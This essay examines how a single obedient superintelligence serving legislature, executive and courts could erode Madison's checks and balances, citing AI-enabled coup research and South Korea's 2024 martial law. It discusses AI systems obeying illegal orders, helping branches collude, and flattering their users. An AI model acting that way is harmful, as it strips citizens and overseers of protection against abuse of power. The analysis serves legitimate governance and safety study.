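# Separation of Powers When One Superintelligence Serves Every Branch of Government

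## Madison's argument and the case of one servant for three branches

The separation of powers divides a government's authority among bodies run by different people: a legislature that makes the law, an executive that carries it out, and courts that decide disputes under it. Its best-known defence is in *The Federalist*, the essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the proposed US Constitution. Madison's argument there assumes that the people who hold office want power and resist losing it. A constitution can therefore set them to guard their offices against each other, and nobody has to be especially good for the arrangement to work.

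Madison had no reason to ask who would do the branches' daily work, because each would have its own clerks, officers and advisers. Suppose instead that one superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best human experts at almost every kind of mental work, obediently did the research, drafting, administration and enforcement for the legislature, executive and courts. Officials would still hold their offices and have the same motives, but they might no longer be able to restrain each other.

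### What the separation forbids

In *The Federalist 47* (1788), Madison answered critics who said that the draft constitution blended the three powers. He agreed that the accumulation of all three in the same hands, whether of one person or many, elected or not, was "the very definition of tyranny", but he disputed how much separation this principle requires. The critics relied on Montesquieu, the French theorist who had taken the British constitution as his model, and Madison pointed out that the British branches shared powers. The king made treaties that had the force of law and appointed the judges, while one house of Parliament was the highest court of appeal. Madison concluded that Montesquieu allowed the branches some share in each other's business and objected only when whoever held the whole power of one branch also held the whole power of another. A ruler with full legislative and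 executive power, for example, could write tyrannical laws in order to execute them tyrannically. Madison then reviewed the American state constitutions and found none that kept the three powers completely apart.

Cass Sunstein (2025), in *The Separation of Powers is a They, Not an It*, argues that lawyers who speak of "the" separation of powers are treating six prohibitions as one. Each of the three branches is forbidden to exercise the powers of either of the other two. The Massachusetts constitution that Madison quoted contains the same six prohibitions. Each has its own justification. For example, Congress may make something a crime but may not decide whom to prosecute, so the government can punish a person only if a second set of officials, with different incentives, agrees that it should, and the courts provide a third check.

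Sunstein acknowledges that none of the six is a logical truth. They rest on uncertain judgments about what different institutions know and what tempts them, and a superintelligence would change how likely some of those judgments are to be right. For example, judges may not write regulations on carcinogens, partly because they know too little about the subject and partly because voters cannot hold them to account. A court with a superintelligent adviser would know as much as any agency, so the first reason would no longer apply, but the second still would. Reasons based on temptation would become stronger. An executive that rules on the legality of its own regulations will tend to find them legal, and a cleverer adviser would only make those rulings harder to fault.

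A shared servant need not formally break any of Sunstein's six separations, because legislators would still vote on the laws and judges would still sign the judgments. Madison's phrase "the same hands" is harder to apply. The powers stay separate if the hands are those of whoever decides, but all three are combined if they are those of whoever does the work. Madison surely meant the first, since nobody supposed that a printer who set both statutes and warrants in type held two kinds of power. But a printer has no influence on the content. A system that drafts the bill, finds the violators and prepares the judge's opinion has a great deal of influence, even if it has no aims of its own, because busy officials adopt much of what their staff put in front of them. The formal separation could therefore survive intact but matter less. Sunstein treats whether the branches could still hold each other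 back as a separate question, under its traditional name, checks and balances.

### Why written limits are not enough

Madison took up that question in *The Federalist 48*. Most of the states had marked out the boundaries of each branch in their constitutions and relied on what he called "parchment barriers". He thought experience had shown these to be inadequate. Virginia's constitution declared the three departments separate, yet the judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their livelihood, and some of them for keeping their posts. Madison quoted Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, who wrote that if the legislature took over the other powers, opposition was unlikely and would be ineffective. In Pennsylvania an official council of censors reviewed the government's record in 1783 and 1784 and found that the legislature had violated the right to jury trial,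 varied judicial salaries that the constitution required to be fixed, and taken over cases that belonged to the courts.

Madison's standard in that essay was that no branch should have an "overruling influence" over another, "directly or indirectly". The example of the Virginian judges shows that he counted dependence as indirect influence, even when nobody gave an order. He thought the legislature was the most dangerous branch partly because its powers were broad and vague, which let it hide its encroachments in complicated measures, whereas an executive or a court that overstepped would be noticed at once. That ranking has aged badly. The executive he described was narrow and simple, but the modern one, as Sunstein notes, issues binding rules and adjudicates a great many disputes, and it can hide encroachments in at least as much complexity. His underlying point, that people cannot resist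 an encroachment they have not noticed, has held up better.

Madison's remedy is in *The Federalist 51*, which scholars usually attribute to him, though Hamilton also claimed it. He wanted each department to have "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others or setting their pay. He made an exception for appointing judges, because they need special qualifications and their permanent tenure soon frees them from any sense of debt to whoever appointed them. The main security was to give officials both the constitutional means to resist encroachment and a personal motive to use them, so that ambition would "counteract ambition". A senator's influence depends on the Senate's power, for example, so a senator will defend that power out of self-interest even when public spirit fails. Madison still saw elections as the primary control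 on government, with rivalry between offices as a backup.

Madison's backup may not work well even among human officials. A legislator whose party holds the presidency may care more about the party's success than about the chamber's rights, and then the legislator's personal interest differs from the interest of the office. The backup needs officials who identify with their branch at least some of the time.

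The courts are a special case because they have little power of their own. Hamilton observed in *The Federalist 78* (1788) that the executive holds the sword and the legislature the purse, while the judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment". It depends on the executive to carry out its judgments, for example by seizing property or opening a cell. How often presidents and officials have balked at this bears on what happens when branches give contradictory orders. Hamilton concluded that liberty had nothing to fear from the courts alone, but everything to fear from a court that had come to depend on another branch "notwithstanding a nominal and apparent separation". His safeguard was life tenure during good behaviour, which protects a judge's salary and seat but doesn't affect who researches the cases or carries out the rulings.

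### Three conditions for a working check

Together, the essays imply that one branch can check another only if it has a motive to resist, knowledge of what the other branch is doing, and the means to stop it. Madison named both motive and means in number 51. The need for knowledge is inferred from his remarks in number 48 about hidden and visible encroachments.

An invented case shows how motive, knowledge and means fit together. A statute lets an agency freeze a suspect's bank account for thirty days, but the agency freezes accounts for ninety. The chair of the committee that wrote the statute has a motive to object, since a limit that agencies ignore makes the committee look foolish. The chair can learn about the longer freezes from public complaints, the agency's own records, and perhaps an employee who talks to a reporter. Congress has the means to cut the agency's budget, and a court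 can order the agency to release the money, though the order works only if someone obeys it. If motive, knowledge or means is missing, the other two achieve little. Jefferson's Virginia lacked both motive and means, because people who owed their jobs to the legislature had neither the wish nor the power to resist it.

### One servant, three branches

Now suppose the same superintelligence works for everyone in the story. It keeps the agency's records and prepares the committee's briefing on them. It drafts the agency's legal defence and the memo that the judge reads before ruling on it. If the judge orders the accounts unfrozen, the system unfreezes them. The committee chair may be as angry as before, but now has to rely on that one system both to learn what happened and to change it.

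A servant without ambition does not directly threaten Madison's scheme, because the scheme depends on the ambition of officials, and they keep theirs. Senior officials may well still want to check one another but come to depend on one source for the knowledge and means to do so. The loss is plainer at lower levels. Madison wrote in Federalist No. 51 that governments arrange even subordinate offices to check one another, so that every individual's private interest helps protect the public's rights. An employee who talks to a reporter provides some of that protection, which is lost if an obedient system replaces the agency's staff.

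A principal is a person or body whose orders a system's builders designed it to carry out. Hamilton used the same word when he argued that letting a legislature override the constitution would make the deputy "greater than his principal". The servant is the superintelligence in its role here, carrying out the orders of those entitled to command it and seeking no power for itself. An executor is whoever turns an official decision into action, such as a soldier, a clerk, a marshal or an AI system. An instance is one running copy of an AI model, with its own instructions and memory. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves and are identical in every copy. "One servant" can therefore mean many thousands of instances, working in different buildings on different orders, that all have the same habits of judgment.

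That last fact makes two designs possible. Under separate command, each branch has its own instance, which takes orders from that branch alone. Under shared rules, one servant works for all three branches, and fixed rules set the authority of a statute from Congress, an instruction from the president within that statute, and a judgment from a court. Separate command copies Madison's structure of rivals, but that structure may not work when the rivals have the same staff. Shared rules build the structure into the servant. Some would reject both designs and either run all execution through one chief executive or keep human beings as the executors.

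Both designs assume an obedient servant that does not deceive its principals or pursue goals of its own. The assumption does not include a duty to refuse illegal orders, which is a further proposal that its supporters call law-following AI. Obedience is a generous assumption, but it is a useful starting point because if the branches can no longer check each other even when the servant behaves perfectly, work on making AI obedient will not restore those checks. The assumption is dropped later, when considering whether instances of the same system can catch each other's faults.

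### How far AI already works in each branch

Nothing like this servant runs a government today, but all three American branches already use AI for some of the tasks it would do. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders surveyed these uses in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (December 2025) and found that AI was changing the government piece by piece, mostly without public notice.

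The executive branch has gone furthest in adopting AI. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 of these as high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is the principal basis for an outcome. More than half of the Justice Department's entries supported law enforcement. Of the high-impact uses already in operation, over 85% lacked some of the information on risk controls that the White House budget office requires. The figures are rough because the agencies write these reports themselves, but a legislator checking those systems would start from an incomplete official record. Some officials expect to go much further. ProPublica reported that staff at a Transportation Department presentation in December 2025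 heard that Google's Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. One of the department's managers predicted that people would eventually just monitor "AI-to-AI interactions".

Judges are more cautious. Northwestern University researchers surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges, and 112 responded. Over 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, mainly for legal research (Northwestern University, *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, 2026). Because more than three-quarters of the sample did not respond, the true share could be much higher or lower. Mistakes have more serious consequences on the bench than elsewhere. The Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel told Axios, in *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026), that if a signed order has something wrong in it, "that's the law". Schneier and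 Sanders are relaxed about individual judges choosing their own tools, but they worry that a large technology company might build and operate one dominant product for the whole judiciary.

Congressional staff use chatbots to draft amendments, suggest witnesses and write the questions members ask those witnesses, according to a Washington Post investigation that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). House guidance forbids staff to let AI finalize legislation, but nobody the reporters asked could name a case of formal discipline for breaking the AI rules. In *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, Stan (2026) reports that congressional lawyers say repairing such bills takes more time than drafting them.

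Different parts of government are choosing the same few AI products. Both chambers of Congress have approved Gemini, which the Transportation Department wants to use for its regulations, along with OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. The Senate's approval includes briefing material, research and analysis, according to the text in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*. The House bought 6,000 licences for Copilot, which declines requests to criticize a party or politician, so a commercial product's setting already limits what some legislative staff can get from it.

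The House is hurrying partly because the executive has a head start, according to people familiar with the House's operations. One of them told the Post that Congress is not performing effective oversight if "we are not keeping pace with how the executive branch is functioning." This is Madison's knowledge condition, and the Senate is some way from meeting it. McDaniel (2026), in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, reported in September that Senate offices have chatbots but are not authorized to use the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate over AI safety.

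## The case for a single line of command

Congress is falling behind the executive in its use of AI, but this matters only if Congress should restrain the executive. Some political thinkers have argued that dividing the power to command is dangerous. Their critics could reply that one person cannot run a whole government, but with a superintelligence, one person could. Under a single line of command, the superintelligence would carry out the orders of one elected chief executive, and anyone else who wanted something done would have to persuade that person.

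### Hobbes and Hamilton

Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, as the English civil wars were ending, and blamed those wars on divided authority. In chapter 18 he argues that a sovereign's powers are useless apart, because a ruler who gives away the army cannot enforce the courts' judgments, and one who gives away taxation cannot pay the soldiers. Hobbes thought the English would never have gone to war if most of them had not come to believe that the king, the Lords and the Commons shared these powers. Chapter 29, on what makes states collapse, gives the general rule that "powers divided mutually destroy each other". Hobbes considered a government to be three factions rather than a state if one body raised the money, one man commanded and the laws needed the consent of a third party.

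That nearly describes the US Constitution, which has lasted for more than two centuries. The United States did have a civil war, but it was fought between states, not between Congress and the president. Hobbes's rule has therefore done badly as a prediction. His argument also supports less than a modern reader might expect, because he accepted that the sovereign could be an assembly, as long as final authority lay in one place. He admitted that subjects might suffer under such a power, but he thought this suffering slight compared with the miseries of civil war.

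In *The Federalist 70*, Hamilton argued for a single president because one person can act with "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch". When several people share executive power, each can blame the others for a failure, and voters cannot work out who deserves punishment. A single executive is also easier to watch. But Hamilton did not extend this argument to the legislature, where he thought quick decisions did more harm than good and disagreement improved deliberation. His essay therefore supports one commander for the executive branch, but not for the whole government.

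His worry about blame applies to checks as well as to committees. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* describes how a second legislative chamber and an executive veto can encourage free riding, in which each reviewer does less work because another will look at the bill later. American courts defer to most economic legislation partly because legislators would take less care if judges reliably caught bad laws. Superintelligent review at every stage would make it even more tempting to assume that someone else had checked.

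### One elected person in control

The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to "a President", and supporters of the unitary executive theory conclude that the president must control everything the executive branch does. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) traces how the Supreme Court has changed its position on this, mostly in cases about firing officials. The Court affirmed the president's power to remove officials in *Myers* (1926), then made a large exception for independent agencies in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). Justice Antonin Scalia was alone in defending the unitary theory in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), but by *Seila Law* (2020) a majority of the Court had adopted his position.

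The democratic argument for the theory is that voters can dismiss a president but not civil servants. If the president can direct civil servants, voters have some indirect control over them. If not, civil servants use public power and voters can do nothing about it. The Court gave weight to this argument in *Seila Law*, noting that only the president and vice president are "elected by the entire Nation".

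One difficulty is that a presidential election is a single choice about thousands of decisions. A voter who likes the president's tax policy and hates the new rule on wetlands cannot express both opinions with one vote, so tighter control of the wetlands office may not make its rule any more popular. Stiglitz (2018) points out in *Folk Theories and Constitutional Values* that judges often prefer one doctrine to another because of an implicit theory about how institutions behave. The claim that presidential control produces accountability is such a theory, and evidence could prove it wrong.

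### How AI could make the theory workable

Whatever the Court decided, no president has had this degree of control in practice. Rozenshtein quotes Harry Truman's forecast for Dwight Eisenhower, a general about to become president: "He'll say, 'Do this! Do that!' And nothing will happen." The executive branch has nearly three million employees in some 400 agencies. Employees can delay or misread an order, and many never learn what the president wants. Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, regards this as the real limit on presidential power and expects AI to remove it. He thinks existing systems, or those of the next few years, would be enough to do so without a superintelligence.

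Rozenshtein describes five ways in which AI could concentrate power in the White House. Attacks by hostile AI systems could keep the country in a permanent emergency, during which courts usually defer to the president. Automated surveillance could let the government enforce every law against every offender, which no government has had the staff to do. Personalized government messages could drown out other accounts of a scandal. Military and cyber operations, run inside systems that are secret and hard to understand, could finish within minutes, before Congress knew of them. These four expand what a president can do, while the fifth concerns whether the rest of the executive branch does what the president wants.

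A single line of command begins with monitoring. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team that answered to the White House, asked federal employees to list what they had done that week. According to Rozenshtein, the team used Llama 2, an AI model that Meta had released for anyone to run, to judge whether their work was critical. Rozenshtein later said he did not know how far the exercise got. The same method would work on every email and memo on government systems, where employees have little legal expectation of privacy, and could detect dissent as easily as idleness.

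The more important step is to train a model on the president's speeches, executive orders, social media posts and other statements to predict what the president would want. Rozenshtein calls this "TrumpGPT". Agencies would run their memos, agendas and recommendations through the model, which would flag anything that departed from the president's likely view. Even the most diligent president has time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues and leaves everything else to subordinates. With the model, the president could have a position on a wetlands permit or the labelling of organic food without having thought about either. The White House would periodically show the president a sample of recent decisions and correct the model to keep its predictions from drifting.

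In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with the law professor Jack Goldsmith, Rozenshtein explained how this might work day to day. Before acting on a decision, a civil servant would have to clear it with the model, which the two men call an "oracle". The effect would be greatest among officials far from the White House who rule on asylum claims, benefits and import fees, because they don't already know the president's mind as close advisers do. Rozenshtein guesses that such rulings make up about 99% of what the executive branch does by volume. If a model scored every asylum application, one adjustment to it could make the whole system stricter or more generous.

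Goldsmith was not convinced that a president's preferences are stable enough for a model to learn. He cited the American strikes on a boat near Venezuela in September 2025, after which Donald Trump said he would not have wanted the second strike. Goldsmith doubted that a model would have predicted this better than the defence secretary and the commander on the spot. Rozenshtein agreed that the model would be least useful in prominent cases like that one, but argued that it only has to represent the president better than a long chain of human subordinates does. Across thousands of obscure decisions, that seems easy to do. Goldsmith also pointed out that officials learn from arguing with each other, and sometimes uncover facts that might change the president's mind. A superintelligence would be much better at predicting the president's opinion, but it could be predicting an opinion formed without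 those facts.

Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the greater source of power is information flowing up to the president. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), he imagines a single model in the Oval Office that gathers what the government knows and advises the president. The president would use one interface, the hub, connected to separate AI agents, each with its own streams of classified and unclassified data. There might be one agent for each department, or one for each task, such as legal analysis or looking for flaws in a plan. Keeping their data separate would help contain mistakes. If a briefing agent invented a fact about an adversary, the others might never see it. DiNapoli considers such a model inevitable because company chiefs and the president's subordinates already use AI to make decisions.

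A single line of command would need both designs, because a president must know what happens in every office to give good instructions and must be able to reach those offices to avoid Eisenhower's position. DiNapoli finds few legal obstacles to his design because most current limits on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which the president need not follow. The Fourth Amendment would still restrict surveillance of Americans, and a federal records law might require the White House to keep the president's questions and the model's answers.

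DiNapoli also raises a basic problem for the unitary theory. Executive branch lawyers have long held that the president must make some decisions personally, such as whether to sign a bill. A president who always defers to the model may not really be making them. In a survey by the software company SAP, 44% of senior executives said they would let AI insights override a decision they had already planned. Models also tend to flatter their users, which DiNapoli warns could create an echo chamber at the top of government. The unitary theory is meant to keep an elected person in control, so it fails if that person only approves what the software suggests.

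Rozenshtein meant his lecture as a warning to the theory's supporters, who treat delay and resistance in the bureaucracy as defects. He suggests that professional independence and expert dissent may help protect the country from tyranny, and he calls perfect presidential control "a recipe for autocracy". His remedies include a specialist inspector general, technical staff for Congress and limits on emergency declarations, though he admits that a president could veto most of them.

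### Whether the branches check each other anyway

A supporter of single command could answer that little separation of powers is left to lose. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in "Separation of Parties, Not Powers", a 2006 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, that Madison's rivalry between branches gave way to rivalry between parties soon after the founding. When one party holds both Congress and the presidency, legislators tend to cooperate with the president, and when different parties hold them, legislators investigate and obstruct. The strength of the checks therefore depends on the last election. The political theorist Jacob Levy (2022), in *The 31st Annual McDonald Lecture in Constitutional Studies*, similarly describes party competition and the separation of powers as having developed separately and fitting together uneasily.

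This undermines Madison's assumption that officials will defend the powers of their own branch, and Levinson and Pildes are largely right about Congress. But separate offices can still be useful to an opposition party. Since 1969, one party has usually held the presidency while the other held at least one chamber of Congress, where it could call witnesses, refuse money, or reject a bill. Under a single line of command, the second party could win the same seats but could investigate or stop its opponent only through a superintelligence that took orders from that opponent. Levinson and Pildes themselves wanted to give opposition parties more power inside government, which is the opposite of putting everything under the winner.

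### What a second body adds to an election

The strongest version of the case for single command relies on elections. If voters can remove a bad president, perhaps they need no other protection. Economists have tested this idea with formal models, the best known of which is in Torsten Persson, Gérard Roland and Guido Tabellini's *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (1997). In the model, politicians want to divert public money to themselves. Economists call these gains rents, which can stand for any abuse of office that harms the public. A constitution cannot list and forbid every abuse in advance, so voters rely on the threat of dismissal, re-electing only politicians who leave them well enough off.

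A simplified version with invented figures shows how much this threat achieves. Suppose the government raises 100 each term and one official controls all of it. Voters announce that they will re-elect the official as long as the amount taken is no more than *r*. The official values money next term at 75% of the same money now. Obeying the voters forever is then worth

*r* + 0.75*r* + 0.75²*r* + … = *r* / (1 − 0.75) = 4*r*.

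An official who takes everything at once gets 100 and nothing afterwards. Obeying a limit of *r* per term is worth 4*r*, so the official obeys only if 4*r* is at least 100. Under this re-election constraint, voters must accept a loss of 25 every term. If they insisted on a limit of 10, obedience would be worth only 40, and the official would take the 100 instead. The threat of dismissal therefore saves voters 75 out of every 100 but cannot save them the other 25.

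Adding a second body can make things worse. Suppose a legislature and an executive can each take public money without the other's consent. If each takes *r*, either could instead take everything the other leaves, which is 100 − *r*. Both will stop at *r* only if 4*r* is at least 100 − *r*, so the smallest possible *r* is 20. Voters then lose 40 in total, compared with 25 under a single official, because two officials must be kept honest and each could take 80 of the 100. Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1996), in *Separation of Powers and Accountability*, had already warned of this "common pool" problem, named for the overuse of shared resources. Brennan and Hamlin (1994), in *A Revisionist View of the Separation of Powers*, also found that dividing power by function can work systematically against voters. The supporters of single command are therefore right that dividing power does not by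 itself protect voters.

The result changes when the two bodies have to agree and their interests conflict. Forteza and Pereyra (2017), in *The trade-off between governance and checks and balances*, borrow a procedure from Persson and his co-authors. The executive sets the total that politicians may take, then the legislature decides who gets it. Because the legislature chooses last, it keeps everything. An executive who set the total at 100 would receive none of it and lose office too. So an executive who values the job at all, even just for the salary, will keep the total as low as voters demand, which can be close to zero. The legislature would like more but cannot raise the total. Forteza and Pereyra reach zero even without an election by assuming that each side dislikes the other's gains.

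These figures assume that politicians care only about money and that voters can see how much they have lost. They also make a single official look more restrained than a second-term president would be. The Constitution bars a president from being elected a third time, so a second-term president has no next term to lose and, in the simplified model, would take all 100. Real presidents also care about their party and their reputation, but in a second term the vote no longer restrains them.

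Hobbes and Hamilton might still object that two bodies that must agree will get nothing done. Stephenson and Nzelibe (2010), in *Political Accountability Under Alternative Institutional Regimes*, compared a president who acts alone with one who needs Congress's consent, and found that the second body's veto need not change how likely a new policy is. They also found that voters without internal checks must rely more on lopsided electoral rewards and punishments, which are a blunt way to control a biased politician. Forteza and Pereyra, in *Separation of Powers with Ideological Parties*, model the partisanship that worries Levinson and Pildes. In their model, checks help voters most clearly where politics is highly polarized and uncompetitive, which is also where an incumbent has the least to fear from an election.

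### What a common servant does to the cost of collusion

The two bodies in these models protect voters only while they fail to collude against voters. Suppose the executive offers to set the total at 100 if the legislature will hand over half. Both would gain, but the executive has to move first, and the legislature can then keep everything. Without a binding promise from the legislature, the executive won't set the total at 100.

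Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort studied a related problem in "Separation of Regulators against Collusive Behavior" (1999). A regulator who knows a firm's true costs can take a bribe to conceal them. In their model, splitting the job between two regulators who each have only part of the information helps because each has less to sell, which makes a corrupt bargain harder to arrange. Anything that makes collusion easier again undoes some of that benefit.

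In the earlier example, if the executive and legislature could make a binding deal without using up any of the 100, they would act as one official, and voters would again have to tolerate a loss of 25. If arranging the deal used up 60, the pair would have only 40 to share, and obedience, worth 4*r*, would beat collusion as soon as *r* reached 10. Arranging a deal uses up little in Levinson and Pildes's unified government, because members of one party already trust each other and have favours to exchange.

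A common servant would probably make a deal between the branches easier for everyone involved. The executive and the legislative leaders could both instruct it to make the payment as soon as the total was set. An obedient servant would do exactly that, so neither side would have to act first. It could find terms acceptable to both before either admitted interest. It would also need no clerks or go-betweens, who might refuse or talk. If it held both bodies' records, it would recombine the information that Laffont and Martimort wanted to keep apart.

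None of this has been tried, and designers could try to make collusion harder. They could bar the servant from carrying messages between branches, or make it keep a log that the opposition party can read. But these rules would limit what its principals may order, and obedience alone does not provide such limits. Collusion still does not make single command the better choice. In this simple model, two bodies that collude perfectly do no more damage than one official, and voters gain if the two have any trouble colluding.

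Persson, Roland and Tabellini found that properly designed checks help voters learn things politicians would prefer to hide, because two bodies with opposed interests have reasons to expose each other. If both bodies depend on the same superintelligence for their facts, the second may have little to add.

### Why a lawful servant does not replace the checks

Goldsmith made the best remaining argument when he asked Rozenshtein why it should be called dictatorship if the president is elected and the AI obeys the law. Many of the abuses that checks have prevented were illegal, and a law-following AI would refuse to carry those out. Its refusal is a more reliable protection than a congressional hearing a year later. Rozenshtein replied that nobody yet knows how to build such a system and that Congress may lack the will to require one.

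Even if engineers succeed in making the servant trustworthy, the people who give it orders can do a great deal of harm lawfully, and Madison's checks are meant to restrain those people. A president might have the servant enforce a trivial paperwork rule against every firm in one industry and ignore the same offence in another. Rozenshtein notes that courts presume that they cannot review decisions not to enforce a law. He adds that Congress set many harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would overlook minor cases. A servant that overlooked nothing would follow the law to the letter and punish far more people than Congress intended. A president who could also decide what the law means would have little to fear from a servant that respects it.

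The law can also change. Forteza and Pereyra describe three Latin American presidents who loosened the checks on themselves by asking voters to approve new constitutions. Hugo Chávez won 72% of the vote in Venezuela in 1999 for changes that included moving legislative powers to the executive. Rafael Correa won 64% in Ecuador in 2008, and Evo Morales won 61% in Bolivia. A superintelligence that followed the law would have had no obvious grounds for refusing to put these constitutions into effect.

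The voters were not necessarily foolish. In Forteza and Pereyra's model, voters give up checks when they expect to gain more from a blocked reform than they will lose from the abuse that comes with it. But a president who strongly wants the power will claim that reform is needed whether or not it is, and voters cannot always tell. *Can political gridlock undermine checks and balances?* (Forteza, Mussio and Pereyra, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which people were more willing to weaken checks when the legislature was blocking change. A president with a superintelligence that worked quickly and well would have an attractive case to put to voters if Congress did neither. If they accepted it, they could later vote against that president, but no second body could limit the damage in the meantime.

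## The case for keeping people in the chain of execution

A second body can limit the damage only if somebody carries out its decisions or refuses to carry out those it opposes. Until now, people have always filled that role. Supporters of keeping them in it argue that the branches' formal powers have always relied on clerks, soldiers and marshals who could stall, object or talk to a reporter. Without those people, how the superintelligence is organised matters less. Under separate command, a legislature's instance could warn it that the president was sending troops, but the troops would be machines that answered to the president. Under shared rules, an error in the rules would apply everywhere at once, with nobody further down to notice it and refuse to act.

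### What officials do besides obey

In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, the legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) describe four checks that would weaken if AI agents replaced the executive branch's staff. Replacing the staff goes further than Rozenshtein's model of the president's preferences, which would leave civil servants in their posts.

Officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, partly for practical reasons. US law protects them from punishment at work if they refuse to break the law, and a later president's prosecutors may charge them if they obey. They also have their own political and moral convictions. An AI agent doesn't face losing a job or going to prison, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect developers to optimise it for obedience unless the law requires otherwise.

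Officials also leak. The public learned of the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed because insiders spoke up. Engineers will have to build government AI to keep secrets, so by default it won't leak. Officials who realise this may give their most controversial jobs to AI, and leaks would then stop first where they are most needed.

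Human administration is slow, which gives courts time to act. An injunction, a court order to stop doing something, is useful only before the action is complete. Suppose an agency decides to cut off 200,000 people's benefits on a legal theory that no court has tested. Human staff might take months, and the first people to lose their benefits could ask a judge to stop the remaining cuts. AI agents might finish overnight, and everyone affected would have to sue afterwards, when remedies are harder to get from the federal government and may come too late to undo the harm.

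Lastly, a victim can usually find out whether the person who harmed them was a federal officer. An AI agent that hacks a rival politician's email may not reveal whom it works for, and a court can do little without a defendant. This loss looks the easiest to repair, since a legislature could require government systems to record which official was responsible for each action.

O'Keefe and colleagues don't oppose using AI in government. They disagree among themselves about how far automation should go, and they leave open the question of when human friction is essential to liberty.

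### A workforce loyal to one leader

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, examines the extreme case. It begins with the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the state and workers to keep the economy going. Anyone planning a coup has to ask some of these people for help, and each of them may refuse or report the plan. Established democracies rarely see coup attempts, partly because soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to democratic institutions.

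A leader whose orders went to robots and drones that could replace soldiers would not need people to agree to carry them out. Automating part of an army might be enough for a coup, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Strikes and civil disobedience would achieve less after a coup if machines could do the strikers' work.

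Such a workforce could come about without anyone intending a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, a head of state argues that the army's machines should obey the commander-in-chief, which sounds reasonable. Tensions with a rival power are rising and the military is in a hurry, so developers train the machines to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. The machines then obey some illegal orders. (Loyalties that a developer secretly builds into a system are a separate danger.)

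Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't think this is inevitable, because they expect people to scrutinise military AI closely and press for it to follow the law. Their argument relies on the historical claim that human reluctance to follow illegal orders has been a crucial check on power. A recent event in South Korea is one way to test that claim.

### South Korea's martial law

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television at 22:27 on 3 December 2024. He accused the opposition, which controlled the legislature, of paralysing the government with impeachments and budget cuts. The constitution obliges the president to lift martial law if a majority of the 300-member National Assembly demands it, so his plan could work only if he kept the Assembly from reaching 151 votes.

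The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in 2025. In the verdict, translated in The Korea Herald's *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, the court found that he had told the commander of the army's special forces and others to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. He telephoned the national police chief six times, and the chief ordered a complete blockade of the Assembly. The defence minister told the counterintelligence command to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the Assembly's speaker and the party leaders. Other troops entered the National Election Commission without a warrant and filmed its computer systems.

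*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how several mid-ranking officers refused or stalled. Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused three times to let helicopters carrying special forces cross Seoul's airspace because the callers requesting clearance would not say clearly what the flight was for. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who had orders to remove lawmakers from the Assembly, told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge leading to it. At the counterintelligence command, the legal director and all six colleagues objected that seizing the election commission's servers would be illegal. The servers stayed where they were, which a lawmaker quoted by The Korea Times (2024) attributed to the unit's "passive resistance". Another legal officer's advice kept one army corps in its barracks, although other corps sent troops.

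Meanwhile, lawmakers climbed the walls to get in, and citizens and legislative aides blocked the soldiers. At 01:02 the Assembly voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, according to Prospect's *How ordinary people stopped a coup in South Korea*. The troops withdrew soon after, and the cabinet lifted the decree before morning.

The defence ministry put the delay that Colonel Kim caused at 42 minutes, The Asia Business Daily reported. The helicopters landed at 23:40. Without the delay, they would have landed at about 22:58, when many lawmakers were still on their way. At least 280 special forces soldiers then spent more than an hour at the building without clearing the chamber, and their restraint probably mattered at least as much as the late arrival. The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the "passive performance of duties by the military and police".

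*Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea* (Delury, 2025) credits the formal institutions instead. The two explanations are compatible, because the soldiers' hesitation made the vote possible and the vote then gave them a lawful reason to leave. But the formal rule was not enough by itself. ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* reports that in 1952 another South Korean president ignored a similar vote to lift martial law. An obedient automated army in 2024 would have approved its own flights and emptied the chamber as instructed.

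### The officials who complied

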